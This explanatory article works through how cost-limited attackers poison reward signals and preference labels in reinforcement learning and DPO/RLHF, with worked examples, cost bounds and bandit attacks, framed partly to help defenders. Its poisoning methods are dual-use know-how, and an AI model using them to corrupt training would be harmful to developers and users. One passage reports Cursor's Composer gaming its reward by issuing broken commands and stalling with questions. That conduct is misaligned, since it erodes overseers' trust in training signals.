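# How cost-limited attackers poison reward and preference feedback in reinforcement learning, and how defenders can use those limits

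## What is feedback poisoning, and what limits the attacker?

Feedback poisoning means deliberately altering the signals from which a machine-learning system learns what counts as good behaviour. The system is usually a reinforcement learning (RL) agent, a program that tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect higher rewards. Changing those rewards is called reward poisoning. Some systems learn instead from people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and the attacker changes those judgments. The attacker does not have to alter the program itself, which runs as its owner designed it but learns something the owner did not want.

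Every altered rating requires an account, a bribe, a break-in or some risk of discovery, which limits how much feedback an attacker can change. Much of the research is therefore about how little an attacker needs to change to succeed.

### Learning from rewards

Researchers describe the agent's surroundings as a set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves the agent to another state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a corridor of five states as its running example. The agent can step left or right, but a step left from the left-most state hits a wall and leaves the agent where it was. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The arithmetic below assumes that the goal is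 the right-hand end, that the step into it gives a total reward of exactly 1, and that the other four states are numbered 1 to 4 from the left.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, so walking right from state 1 is worth $-0.1 - 0.09 - 0.081 + 0.729 = 0.458$. The Q-value of an action is the expected total of discounted rewards from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards:

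$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In state 1, stepping right has a Q-value of 0.458. Stepping left wastes a move and has a Q-value of $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.458 = 0.312$. The best policy takes the action with the higher Q-value, here by a gap of 0.146.

The agent does not know these values at the start. Q-learning, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues attack, keeps a table of guesses and corrects one entry after every step:

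$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far a single experience shifts the guess. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the reward, the entry immediately moves by an extra $\alpha\delta$. The error can then spread because the updates for neighbouring states use the same entry in their max term.

In the corridor, the attacker wants the agent to turn left at state 1 and bump into the wall forever. Under the true rewards, that behaviour is worth $-0.1/(1-0.9) = -1$, which is 1.458 less than the best policy gets from the same state. Regret is the running total of such shortfalls in true reward. If an agent learns well, its average shortfall per episode (one run from start to finish) shrinks towards zero, but an agent that keeps bumping into the wall adds 1.458 to its regret in every episode that starts at state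 1.

### Learning from preferences

Nobody can write down a formula for the reward of a tactful reply. Developers of language models therefore collect preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label that marks the better one. To turn labels into rewards they commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, state as follows. If the responses $y_w$ and $y_l$ to prompt $x$ have hidden rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$, a person prefers $y_w$ with probability

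$$\sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \text{where} \quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between the rewards matters. Equal rewards give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this formula in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, to make the collected labels as probable as possible. They then train the language model against those scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the version they started from. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning, developers give a language model a prompt, rate its responses, and update it to make highly rated responses more likely.

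Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ on the pairs themselves, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the policy to it. The term $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as the reward, so the loss falls as the policy raises the winner's probability, relative to the reference, more than the loser's. Swapping the two responses (a label flip) reverses the sign of everything inside $\sigma$, so training favours the response that people rejected. A flipped label affects the policy directly in DPO, whereas in RLHF it distorts the reward model, which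 is then used to train the policy.

### Who can touch the feedback

Some systems take their rewards from users. Zhang and colleagues point to recommendation systems that treat clicks, purchases or viewing time as rewards, and to chatbots that treat a user's mood as one. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has its own coding model called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses into reward signals and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens (fragments of text) from real sessions. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as a further reward signal in an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably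 amplified this shift, together with other changes. This was reinforcement learning without an attacker, so the case shows only that user feedback can affect a model's behavior.

Documented attacks are harder to find, and one that researchers often cite, on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, is weak evidence of reward poisoning. Zhang and colleagues give Tay as a real-world example of the threat. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and shut it down within a day, after users got it to post racist and misogynistic messages. CNN (2016) reported that Tay would repeat anything a user wrote after the phrase "repeat after me", and that others tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. Repeating text on command requires no learning, though it is not publicly known whether Microsoft built in this behavior or Tay acquired it. Tay did pick up language from its conversations, so some of the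 damage may have come from learning. But neither CNN nor Fortune (2016) mentioned a reward signal, and according to Fortune, Microsoft admitted to a "critical oversight" without saying what it was. Tay is still good evidence that strangers will organize to corrupt a public chatbot.

Email provides a better example, because the poisoning was deliberate and came through a feedback button. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that spammers tried to throw off Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This too was not reinforcement learning, since the filter is a classifier that sorts mail into two classes. Bursztein's remedies include limiting how many examples any one user can contribute to training. The attacker then needs more accounts, which he notes black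 markets routinely sell, so the limit puts something like a price on each false label.

An attacker could also submit poisoned feedback as a paid annotator. Landymore's Futurism article, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into…*, relays reporting by the magazine Inc. that contractors for the data company Scale AI submitted gibberish and chatbot output to a program for training Google's AI between March 2023 and April 2024, and that many were paid for it. Scale AI disputes the account and says it removed spam before anything reached customers. The contractors wanted money and weren't trying to steer a model, and the article does not say that their work was used for reinforcement learning. Still, someone who can submit nonsense without being caught could presumably also submit feedback designed to steer a model.

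Suppliers of datasets and simulators have the widest access. Yang and colleagues follow common practice by running their experiments on three preference datasets that other research groups compiled. Whoever compiles a dataset could flip labels before releasing it. Jackson and colleagues explain that developers train coding models largely in simulated environments. Whoever builds the simulator controls its rewards.

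Jackson and colleagues also describe reward hacking, which looks much like poisoning from the outside, but in which the agent exploits a flaw in a reward that nobody has tampered with. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor fixed both problems by rewriting the reward, but that would not stop an outsider from feeding false numbers into a well-designed one.

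### Measuring the cost of an attack

Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change each reward by at most $\Delta$. An attack can also be measured by the total size of its changes, or by the number of steps or episodes altered. For preference data, the natural measure is the number of label flips.

These measures can rank the same two attacks differently. Suppose the corridor agent learns from a stored log that contains ten bumps against the wall at state 1, each with a reward of −0.1, spread over four episodes. The learner estimates the reward for a bump by averaging these records. If the attacker raises that average to +0.05, the estimated value of bumping forever becomes $0.05/0.1 = 0.5$, which is higher than the 0.458 for walking right, so the agent stays at the wall. The attacker can produce this same estimate by raising the reward in one record by 1.5 or in all ten by 0.15.

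| Measure | One record raised by 1.5 | Ten records raised by 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single change | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Total change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Altered steps | 1 | 10 |
| Altered episodes | 1 | 4 |

The two attacks change the rewards by the same total amount. The ten-record attack alters ten times as many steps, but its largest change is one-tenth the size. The right measure of an attack's size depends on what the defender checks. A filter that rejects rewards above 1 stops the one-record attack, whose altered reward is 1.4, but misses the ten-record attack. An auditor who compares one of the ten records, chosen at random, with its true reward is certain to find the ten-record attack but has a one-in-ten chance of finding the one-record attack.

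Zhang and colleagues use "attack cost" to mean the number of rounds in which the agent's Q-table does not yet favour the target policy (the policy the attacker wants the agent to learn). This is a measure of delay, so it can't be used to judge how much feedback the attacker altered.

### Two attackers who are easy to confuse

One kind of attacker has a fixed budget and does as much harm as it can within that budget. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) gives a small numerical example, in which the attacker leaves the rewards alone and distorts the agent's picture of how the environment behaves. The environment is one of two equally likely versions. Making the agent mistake the first for the second costs 1.5, and the reverse costs 2. The agent's regret rises with the attacker's average budget until the budget reaches 0.711. Regret then levels off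 at about 44% of the highest value the agent could expect without an attack. Deceiving the agent every time would cost 1.75 on average, and more than half of that spending would do no further harm.

The other kind of attacker has a fixed goal and tries to reach it at minimum cost. Suppose both kinds have a total budget of 3 in the corridor. A minimum-cost attacker that changes only the ten bump records reaches its goal after raising them by just over 1.46 in total. It stops there, and would do so even with a budget of 300. The harm-maximizing attacker looks for further damage to do with the remaining 1.54.

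If the defender knows the attacker's budget, the true feedback must lie within that distance of the recorded feedback, and the defender can prepare for the worst case in that region. Yang and colleagues assume the defender has the possibly corrupted dataset and an upper bound $K$ on the number of flips, but has no clean labels for comparison and does not know which labels were flipped. With a minimum-cost attacker, the defender may not know an upper limit on the changes. But this attacker stops as soon as the target policy wins, so that policy only slightly outperforms the next-best policy under the poisoned rewards. That small gap can help the defender identify the target policy and estimate the original rewards.

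The two descriptions can overlap, because a budgeted attacker may also have a target. The attacker will reach it exactly when the target's minimum cost is within the budget. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) study this combination in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* and ask in which environments the attacker cannot reach the target.

An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular policy and untargeted if any bad outcome will do. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies an untargeted attacker that corrupts the rewards in a fixed fraction of time steps to lower the agent's return and is penalized for going over budget. The agent adapts to a record of recent experience after training, so poisoning does not always require access to the training run.

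An offline attacker edits a stored dataset and can see all of it before choosing what to change, while an online attacker must alter each reward as it arrives. Zhang and colleagues consider the online problem harder.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021) require any model of an attack to specify the attacker's objective, knowledge and available manipulations. Zhang and colleagues study a white-box attacker, which knows the environment and the learning algorithm and watches the Q-table change, but cannot see future randomness. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a black-box method called the Policy Contrast Attack, which works against agents that learn offline. An attacker who knows less tends to spend more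 money. For example, one who does not know that the gap at state 1 is 0.146 cannot stop just past it, and must either spend more than necessary or risk falling short.

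## How does an attacker find the cheapest change to a fixed set of rewards?

An offline attacker, who can edit all the rewards before training begins, can find the cheapest attack by solving a single optimization problem.

### The optimization problem

The attacker starts with the true rewards $R(s,a)$, one for each action $a$ in each state $s$, and a target policy $\pi_\dagger$. It looks for poisoned rewards $\hat R$ that stay as close as possible to $R$ but make the target policy the best one. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

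$$\min_{\hat R}\ \|\hat R - R\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\rho^{\,\pi_\dagger} \ \ge\ \hat\rho^{\,\pi} + \epsilon \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \neq \pi_\dagger .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the attack margin, the amount by which the target must beat every alternative. The alternatives are all other deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state. The attacker's measure of cost depends on $p$. With $p=1$ the cost is the sum of the sizes of the changes, with $p=2$ it is the square root of the sum of their squares, and with $p=\infty$ it is the size of the largest change.

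The score $\rho^\pi$ of a policy is its average reward per step, with earlier steps counting for more:

$$\rho^\pi = \sum_s \mu^\pi(s)\, R(s,\pi(s)).$$

The weight $\mu^\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$. These shares form the policy's occupancy measure. They are fixed because they depend on how the environment moves the agent between states, which the attacker does not change. Each condition in the problem is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards. This makes the problem convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum and standard software can find it.

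The margin is there partly to ensure that a cheapest attack exists. If the target could win by any amount, however small, the attacker could always lower the cost by shrinking the lead a little more.

### Comparing the target with its neighbors

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) showed in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* that the attacker needs to compare the target policy only with its neighbors, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|S|(|A|-1)$ neighbors, compared with $|A|^{|S|}-1$ rival deterministic policies in all. For an environment with 100 states and two actions, this reduces the number of conditions from about $10^{30}$ in the problem as written to 100.

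The proof rests on an identity. Write $\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}$ for the neighbor that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and otherwise copies the target. Then

$$\rho^{\pi_\dagger} - \rho^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}} = \mu^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)\,\Big(Q^{\pi_\dagger}(s,\pi_\dagger(s)) - Q^{\pi_\dagger}(s,a)\Big),$$

where $Q^{\pi_\dagger}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ once and following the target policy afterwards. If the target beats every neighbor, the bracket is positive for every state and every alternative action, so no single deviation from the target ever pays. The score gap between the target and any other policy is a weighted sum of these same brackets, so combinations of deviations don't pay either. The target is therefore optimal.

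The target also beats more distant rivals, which differ from it in several states, by the full margin. Since such a rival scores worse than the target, switching to the target's action in at least one of those states would improve it. Repeating this step eventually produces a policy that differs from the target in only one state. Every switch raises the score, so the original rival scores lower than this neighbor, which already trails the target by at least $\epsilon$.

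The argument fails if the target policy never reaches some state. A policy's action in a state it never visits doesn't affect its score, so no change to the rewards can make the target score higher than a neighbor that differs only there. For example, if every run starts at state 1, the corridor agent that bumps into the wall there never reaches state 3, so a policy that differs only in state 3 has the same score. Banihashem and colleagues, like Rakhsha and colleagues, therefore assume that the environment is ergodic, which here means that every policy spends some share of its time in every state.

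Rarely visited states also make the attack harder. By the identity above, a score margin of 0.1 requires a Q-value lead of 10 in a state where the neighbor spends 1% of its time.

### Three actions, three cheapest attacks

Suppose there is one state and three actions, whose true rewards are 10, 3 and 9. With only one state, a policy's score is the reward of the action it picks. The attacker wants the agent to choose action 2 with a margin of 1, so after the attack, the reward for action 2 must be at least 1 higher than each of the other two rewards.

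With the least-squares measure ($p=2$), let $t$ be the new reward for action 2. The attacker lowers the other two rewards to $t-1$ and no further, so it minimizes

$$(11-t)^2 + (t-3)^2 + (10-t)^2 .$$

The minimum is at 8, the average of 11, 3 and 10. The poisoned rewards are therefore 7, 8 and 7. The changes are −3, +5 and −2, so the cost is $\sqrt{9+25+4} = \sqrt{38}$, or about 6.2.

If the attacker minimizes the total change ($p=1$), the minimum is 8. Action 1's reward starts 7 above action 2's and must end 1 below it, so the two rewards must change by at least 8 in total. Raising action 2 from 3 to 11 does this, and it also puts action 2 above action 3 without any further edit. Another solution with the same total change is to lower action 1 to 9 and raise action 2 to 10.

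To minimize the largest change ($p=\infty$), the attacker splits the same swing of 8 equally between actions 1 and 2. Action 1's reward falls from 10 to 6, and action 2's rises from 3 to 7. Action 3's reward must fall from 9 to 6 or below, and any value from 5 to 6 keeps the largest change at 4.

| What the attacker minimizes | Poisoned rewards | Total change | Least-squares cost | Largest change |
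|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares cost | 7, 8, 7 | 10 | 6.2 | 5 |
| Total change | 10, 11, 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Largest change | 6, 7, 6 | 11 | 6.4 | 4 |

These attacks leave different traces. The least-squares attack hides action 1's advantage over action 3 by leaving the two exactly tied, which would look odd in rewards that came from noisy measurements. The attack that raises action 2 to 11 leaves the other two rewards true, but 11 is higher than any genuine reward, so a filter with a ceiling of 10 would catch it. An attacker who expected that filter could switch to rewards of 9, 10 and 9 with the same total change, but this would leave actions 1 and 3 tied. Minimizing the largest change keeps every reward inside the original range and makes each edit fairly small, but it alters all three rewards.

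In every case the strongest rival ends up exactly 1 behind the target. The least-squares measure is the most convenient for a defender trying to recover the true rewards, since the cheapest attack is unique for any finite $p$ above 1, as Banihashem and colleagues note.

### Poisoning a batch of records

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) works out the attack for an agent that learns from stored records. Each record holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The agent estimates the environment's behavior by counting where each action led, and each reward by averaging the recorded ones. It then computes the best policy as though these estimates were exact. The attacker sees all the records and knows the learning method, but changes only the rewards.

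Ma and colleagues set the margin on Q-values instead of scores. In every state, the target action's Q-value must be at least $\epsilon$ higher than any other action's. This condition applies to each state separately, so the attack is possible even in states that the target policy never visits. But the data must contain every action in every state at least once, because otherwise the agent has no reward estimate for the attacker to shift.

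Given such data, the attacker can force any target policy. One crude way is to overwrite every reward in the log. With a margin of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the attacker sets the reward to 0.1 wherever a record shows the target action and to −0.9 everywhere else. In every state, the target action is then worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. By solving the optimization problem instead, the attacker can keep as much of the original log as possible.

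Often several records describe the same action in the same state. Ma and colleagues proved that at least one cheapest attack shifts all of these records by the same amount. In the corridor, raising ten wall-bump records by 0.15 each has a least-squares cost of 0.47, whereas raising one of them by 1.5 has a cost of 1.5. An attacker who minimizes the total change instead can use either option, because both change the rewards by 1.5 in total.

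They also bounded the cost in advance. Let $\Delta$ be the target's worst shortfall: the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action's original Q-value trails the best alternative, plus the margin. If the log has $T$ records and the rarest state-action pair appears $n$ times, then

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\, n^{1/p} \ \le\ \text{minimum cost}\ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\, T^{1/p}.$$

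Both bounds are proportional to $\Delta$, so forcing a policy that was already nearly optimal takes only a small change to the rewards. For the largest-change measure, the powers of $n$ and $T$ become 1, so a bigger log gives no protection. The bounds are loose, though. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the upper bound is at least 19 times the lower.

The smallest experiment had two states and two actions, with a reward of 1 for staying put and 0 for moving to the other state. The attacker wanted the agent to move every time, with a margin of 1. The lowest-cost attack swapped the rewards, changing each of the four records by 1 for a least-squares cost of 2. The bounds put this cost between 0.1 and 3.8.

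For comparison, Ma and colleagues edited the same log with reward shaping, a standard way to speed up learning by adding or subtracting rewards according to how promising each state is. Shaping also changed every reward by exactly 1, but the agent still learned to stay. A defender who knew only the size of the edit could not have told this harmless change from the attack.

They then ran three larger tests. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid, losing 1 point for stepping on an ordinary cell and 10 for a bad one, and the attacker chose a different route for it. In the second, on another grid, the attacker diverted the agent from a nearby goal to a more distant one. In the third, a simulated vehicle normally drove to the point (0, 0), and the attacker wanted it to stop at (0, 1). The agent learned from 400 time steps of random driving and used a linear quadratic regulator, a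 standard control method in which the steering force is a linear function of position and velocity. For each test, the table compares the size of the attack with the size of all the original rewards, using the same measure.

| Task | Least-squares cost, out of | Total change, out of | Rewards altered when minimizing total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with one goal | 2.64 of 21.61 | 3.27 of 105 | 1 |
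| Grid with two goals | 0.38 of 11.09 | 1.05 of 121 | 12 of 124 |
| Vehicle | 0.73 of 112.94 | 5.44 of 2,088.57 | 10 of 400 |

All the attacks worked, and the vehicle's learned control rule matched the attacker's target to the precision reported. The percentages make the attacks look a little smaller than they are. Adding 100 to every reward in a task that never ends would not change which policy is best, but it would make the same attack a much smaller percentage of the rewards. The change per record is more informative. In the least-squares attack on the vehicle, its root mean square is about 0.04, which modest measurement noise could easily hide. Minimizing the total change instead concentrates it in ten records, at roughly 0.54 each.

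The most surprising result is the single edit in the first grid, which added 3.27 to the reward for choosing "up" at the goal. The agent stays at the goal forever and keeps choosing actions, each of which originally earned a reward of 0. After the edit, it can collect 3.27 at every step once it arrives, so it takes a shorter route, even though that route crosses two of the bad cells. The attack depends on the agent continuing to collect rewards at the goal. If the training program ended each run there, the attacker would need a different change to the rewards, probably a larger one.

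In the vehicle example, the attacker's choice of target is also limited, because a linear quadratic regulator can learn only linear rules that are optimal for some loss function of the right form. Ma and colleagues also replaced the attacker's optimization problem with a stricter, convex one. The attack they found is guaranteed to work, but a smaller change to the rewards may also work.

### Changing where actions lead

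An attacker with access to a simulator could also alter its transitions, the probabilities that determine which state follows each action. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of inventory management, where product supply and demand drive changes of state, so someone who can influence the market can influence the transitions.

Rakhsha and colleagues proved that an attacker who changes only the rewards can always succeed in an ergodic environment, and they bounded the attack's cost for agents that maximize their average reward over time. The upper bound comes from a simple attack that leaves the target policy's rewards unchanged and lowers the rest. In the three-action example, this attack keeps action 2's reward at 3 and lowers the other two to 2, which are cuts of 8 and 7. Its least-squares cost is $\sqrt{113}$, or about 10.6, compared with 6.2 for the cheapest attack. The lower bound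 is half the largest of these cuts, times a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how similar the next states are across different actions. The example has only one state, so the factor is 1 and the bound is 4, which equals the attacker's minimum cost under the largest-change measure.

Changing transitions is less dependable than changing rewards. The attacker makes a rival action unattractive by making it lead to a worse state more often. If all the states are about equally good, this accomplishes little, and an attack through transitions alone may be impossible.

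In a longer version of the work, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, let the attacker combine both methods. Changing a reward by one unit costs $C_r$, and changing a transition probability by one unit costs $C_p$. Shifting a probability $q$ from a state worth $V_{\text{high}}$ to one worth $V_{\text{low}}$ changes two probabilities, so it costs $2qC_p$. It lowers the action's value by $\gamma q (V_{\text{high}} - V_{\text{low}})$. Lowering the reward by that same amount would cost $C_r$ times as much as the amount itself. The attacker should therefore prefer the transition whenever

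$$\gamma\, C_r\,(V_{\text{high}} - V_{\text{low}}) > 2\,C_p .$$

In the experiments, $C_r$ was 3, $C_p$ was 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so redirecting the agent cost less than changing its reward whenever the two states' values differed by more than about 0.67.

One test environment was a chain of four states in which the agent could go left or right. Its move succeeded 90% of the time, and otherwise it landed in a random state. The attacker wanted it always to go right. Reward attacks succeeded at every margin the researchers tried, but cost more as the margin grew. The researchers found no transition-only attack for margins above 0.75. Changing both rewards and transitions could cost much less than changing either alone, but the saving depends on their relative costs, which the researchers simply set at three to one, with rewards costing more.

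Attacking rewards and transitions together is also a harder problem to solve. Changing transitions changes how often each policy visits each state (its occupancy measure), so the problem is no longer convex. Rakhsha and colleagues instead used a search that tries many starting points and keeps the best result, which may not be the true minimum. With 100 states, this took 273 seconds, against 0.61 seconds for the exact reward-only attack. Neither time would much hinder a determined attacker, but these environments are tiny, and the researchers left large and continuous ones to future work.

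Banihashem and colleagues computed the effect of an attack on the chain. Under the true rewards, the best policy scores 0.34 and the target policy scores −0.42. After a least-squares attack on the rewards with a margin of 0.1, the target policy scores 0.11 and the formerly best policy scores −0.03. An agent that trusts the altered rewards therefore expects 0.11 from the target policy but actually gets −0.42.

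### Attackers who do not know the learning algorithm

Ma's attacker has to know how the agent turns data into estimates. Rakhsha's attacker doesn't know the agent's algorithm, but it knows the true environment exactly and assumes the agent will find the best policy for the rewards it sees. That assumption is safe for an agent that can solve a four-state chain exactly, but less safe for deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks approximate the values or the policy. Two such algorithms can learn different policies from the same data, and neither is guaranteed to find the best one.

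*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) presents the policy contrast attack for this setting. The black-box attacker has two budgets, one for the change to each record and one for the total change. Among the policies that the dataset covers, it looks for some that perform badly and some that perform well, then alters the rewards so that the bad ones look good and the good ones look bad. Coverage matters because offline algorithms are commonly built to avoid actions that rarely appear in the data, so making such an action look attractive would probably waste budget.

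This attacker gives up the guarantee of minimum cost and increases the contrast as much as its budgets allow. Xu and colleagues report that the attack is efficient against state-of-the-art offline algorithms on several datasets. They call it universal, but that claim rests partly on experiments and partly on what they describe as theoretical insights, so an algorithm they did not test might resist it better.

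The limit on each record can block an attack, however large the total budget is. In the three-action example, suppose the attacker can change each reward by at most 3.5. It can then lower action 1 to 6.5 and raise action 2 to 6.5, which only produces a tie. With a limit of 4, it can reach the full margin of 1.

Later papers study attacks other than direct edits to the rewards that an agent learns from. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concerns an attacker who works through the policy of a second agent in the same environment, so the distance between true and poisoned rewards is no longer the natural measure of the attacker's effort. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (2024) covers attacks on methods that use old data to estimate how well a new policy would perform. An attacker who corrupts such an estimate could persuade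 the owner to deploy a bad policy without interfering with its training. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on coverage itself.

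## How can an attacker cheaply steer an agent while it is still learning?

An online attacker doesn't know how the rest of training will go, but it can keep its total change to the rewards small by choosing when to act. It lowers the reward only when the agent departs from the target policy, and by enough to make the target action look better. The agent gradually stops taking other actions, which leaves the attacker with almost nothing to change.

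### Paying only for deviations

How much feedback the attacker must change depends on how quickly the agent learns. Most of the theory assumes a no-regret learner, whose average loss relative to the best fixed policy shrinks to zero over time. The attacker's penalties make the target policy the best one available, so every deviation from it adds to that loss. The learner can therefore deviate on only a shrinking share of steps.

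For many of these algorithms, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that allows about 1,000 deviations. If the attacker lowers the reward by at most 1 each time, the total change is at most 1,000, or an average of 0.001 per step, and the other 999,000 rewards are genuine. Over a hundred million steps, there would be about 10,000 deviations and the average change would fall to 0.0001 per step. The attack has sublinear cost, meaning that the total change grows more slowly than training time, so the average change per step tends to zero. A faster learner takes less total change to attack because it stops deviating sooner, which also leaves an auditor fewer altered rewards to find.

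It also matters whether the attacker raises or lowers rewards. In the earlier example with three actions worth 10, 3 and 9, an offline attacker could minimize the total change by raising the reward for action 2 from 3 to 11, a change of 8. An online attacker would have to add 8 every time the agent took action 2, which comes to almost 8 million over a million steps. Lowering the other two rewards to 2 takes a larger total change offline, 8 plus 7, or 15. Online, the attacker makes those cuts only when the agent takes one of the other two actions, so if it does so a thousand times, the total change is at most 8,000.

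### Bandits

The simplest version of the problem, called a multi-armed bandit after the slot machine, has a single state. In each round the learner pulls one of several arms and receives a random reward, and it tries to find the arm with the highest average reward. Websites use bandit algorithms to choose which news articles or advertisements to show.

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker who sees which arm the learner pulled and what it earned, then alters the reward before the learner receives it. Suppose first that the attacker knows every arm's true average. It can then lower each better arm to just below the target. A learner with logarithmic regret pulls each inferior arm only about $\log T$ times in $T$ rounds, so the expected total cost is at most proportional to

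$$\log T \sum_{i \neq \text{target}} \max(\mu_i - \mu_{\text{target}} + \epsilon,\ 0),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average reward of arm $i$ and $\epsilon$ is the attack margin. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8 and that of a billion is 20.7, so training for a thousand times as long raises this bound by only half.

An attacker who doesn't know the arms' average rewards could subtract the same amount from every reward except the target arm's. This works only if the amount exceeds the largest gap between the target's average and a better arm's, and a cautiously high guess changes the rewards more than necessary. Jun and colleagues designed attacks on two popular algorithms in which the attacker instead estimates the averages from the rewards it sees.

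An epsilon-greedy learner usually pulls the arm with the best average reward so far but sometimes explores by picking an arm at random. Whenever it pulls an arm other than the attacker's target, the attacker lowers the reward until that arm's recorded average is safely below the target's. The learner then pulls other arms only when it explores. If it explores with probability $1/t$ in round $t$, it explores fewer than ten times on average in 10,000 rounds. In a simulation with two arms, the learner pulled the worse arm 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 times without the attack.

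The other algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average so far, $N_i$ is the number of times the learner has pulled it, and $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. The second term grows while the learner neglects an arm, so the learner occasionally comes back to it. To make these returns rare, the attacker pushes the arm's average below the target's by an extra amount $\Delta_0$. Jun and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the learner then pulls each non-target arm at most $2 + 9(\sigma^2/\Delta_0^2)\log T$ times. If the attacker knows $T$ in advance, it can set $\Delta_0 = \sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, which makes this limit 11 however long training lasts. In a simulation of ten million rounds, the learner pulled the non-target arm only twice.

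Those few changes may be easy to notice. In the UCB simulations, the attacker made a large change early on, which kept the other arm unattractive for many rounds. The proofs allow changes of any size. They also assume that the attacker knows $\sigma$ and that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that a system with bounded or discrete rewards, such as clicks, needs a new analysis.

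An attacker may not know which algorithm the learner uses. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) presents an attack designed for any bandit algorithm with logarithmic regret. The attacker estimates how far each arm's average reward exceeds the target arm's, adds an allowance for the uncertainty in both averages, and subtracts the result from the reward whenever the learner pulls that arm. The total cost is again logarithmic. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, the attack had a slightly higher cost than the specialized attack against epsilon-greedy and a much higher cost than the specialized attack against UCB.

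Liu and Shroff conclude that no good bandit algorithm can withstand such an attack. Their result depends on the attacker seeing the learner's choice before acting. Other researchers have built robust bandit algorithms for attackers that must prepare their changes to all the arms before the learner chooses one. A learner that chooses at random is then hard to target, because the attacker can't tell which arm it will choose.

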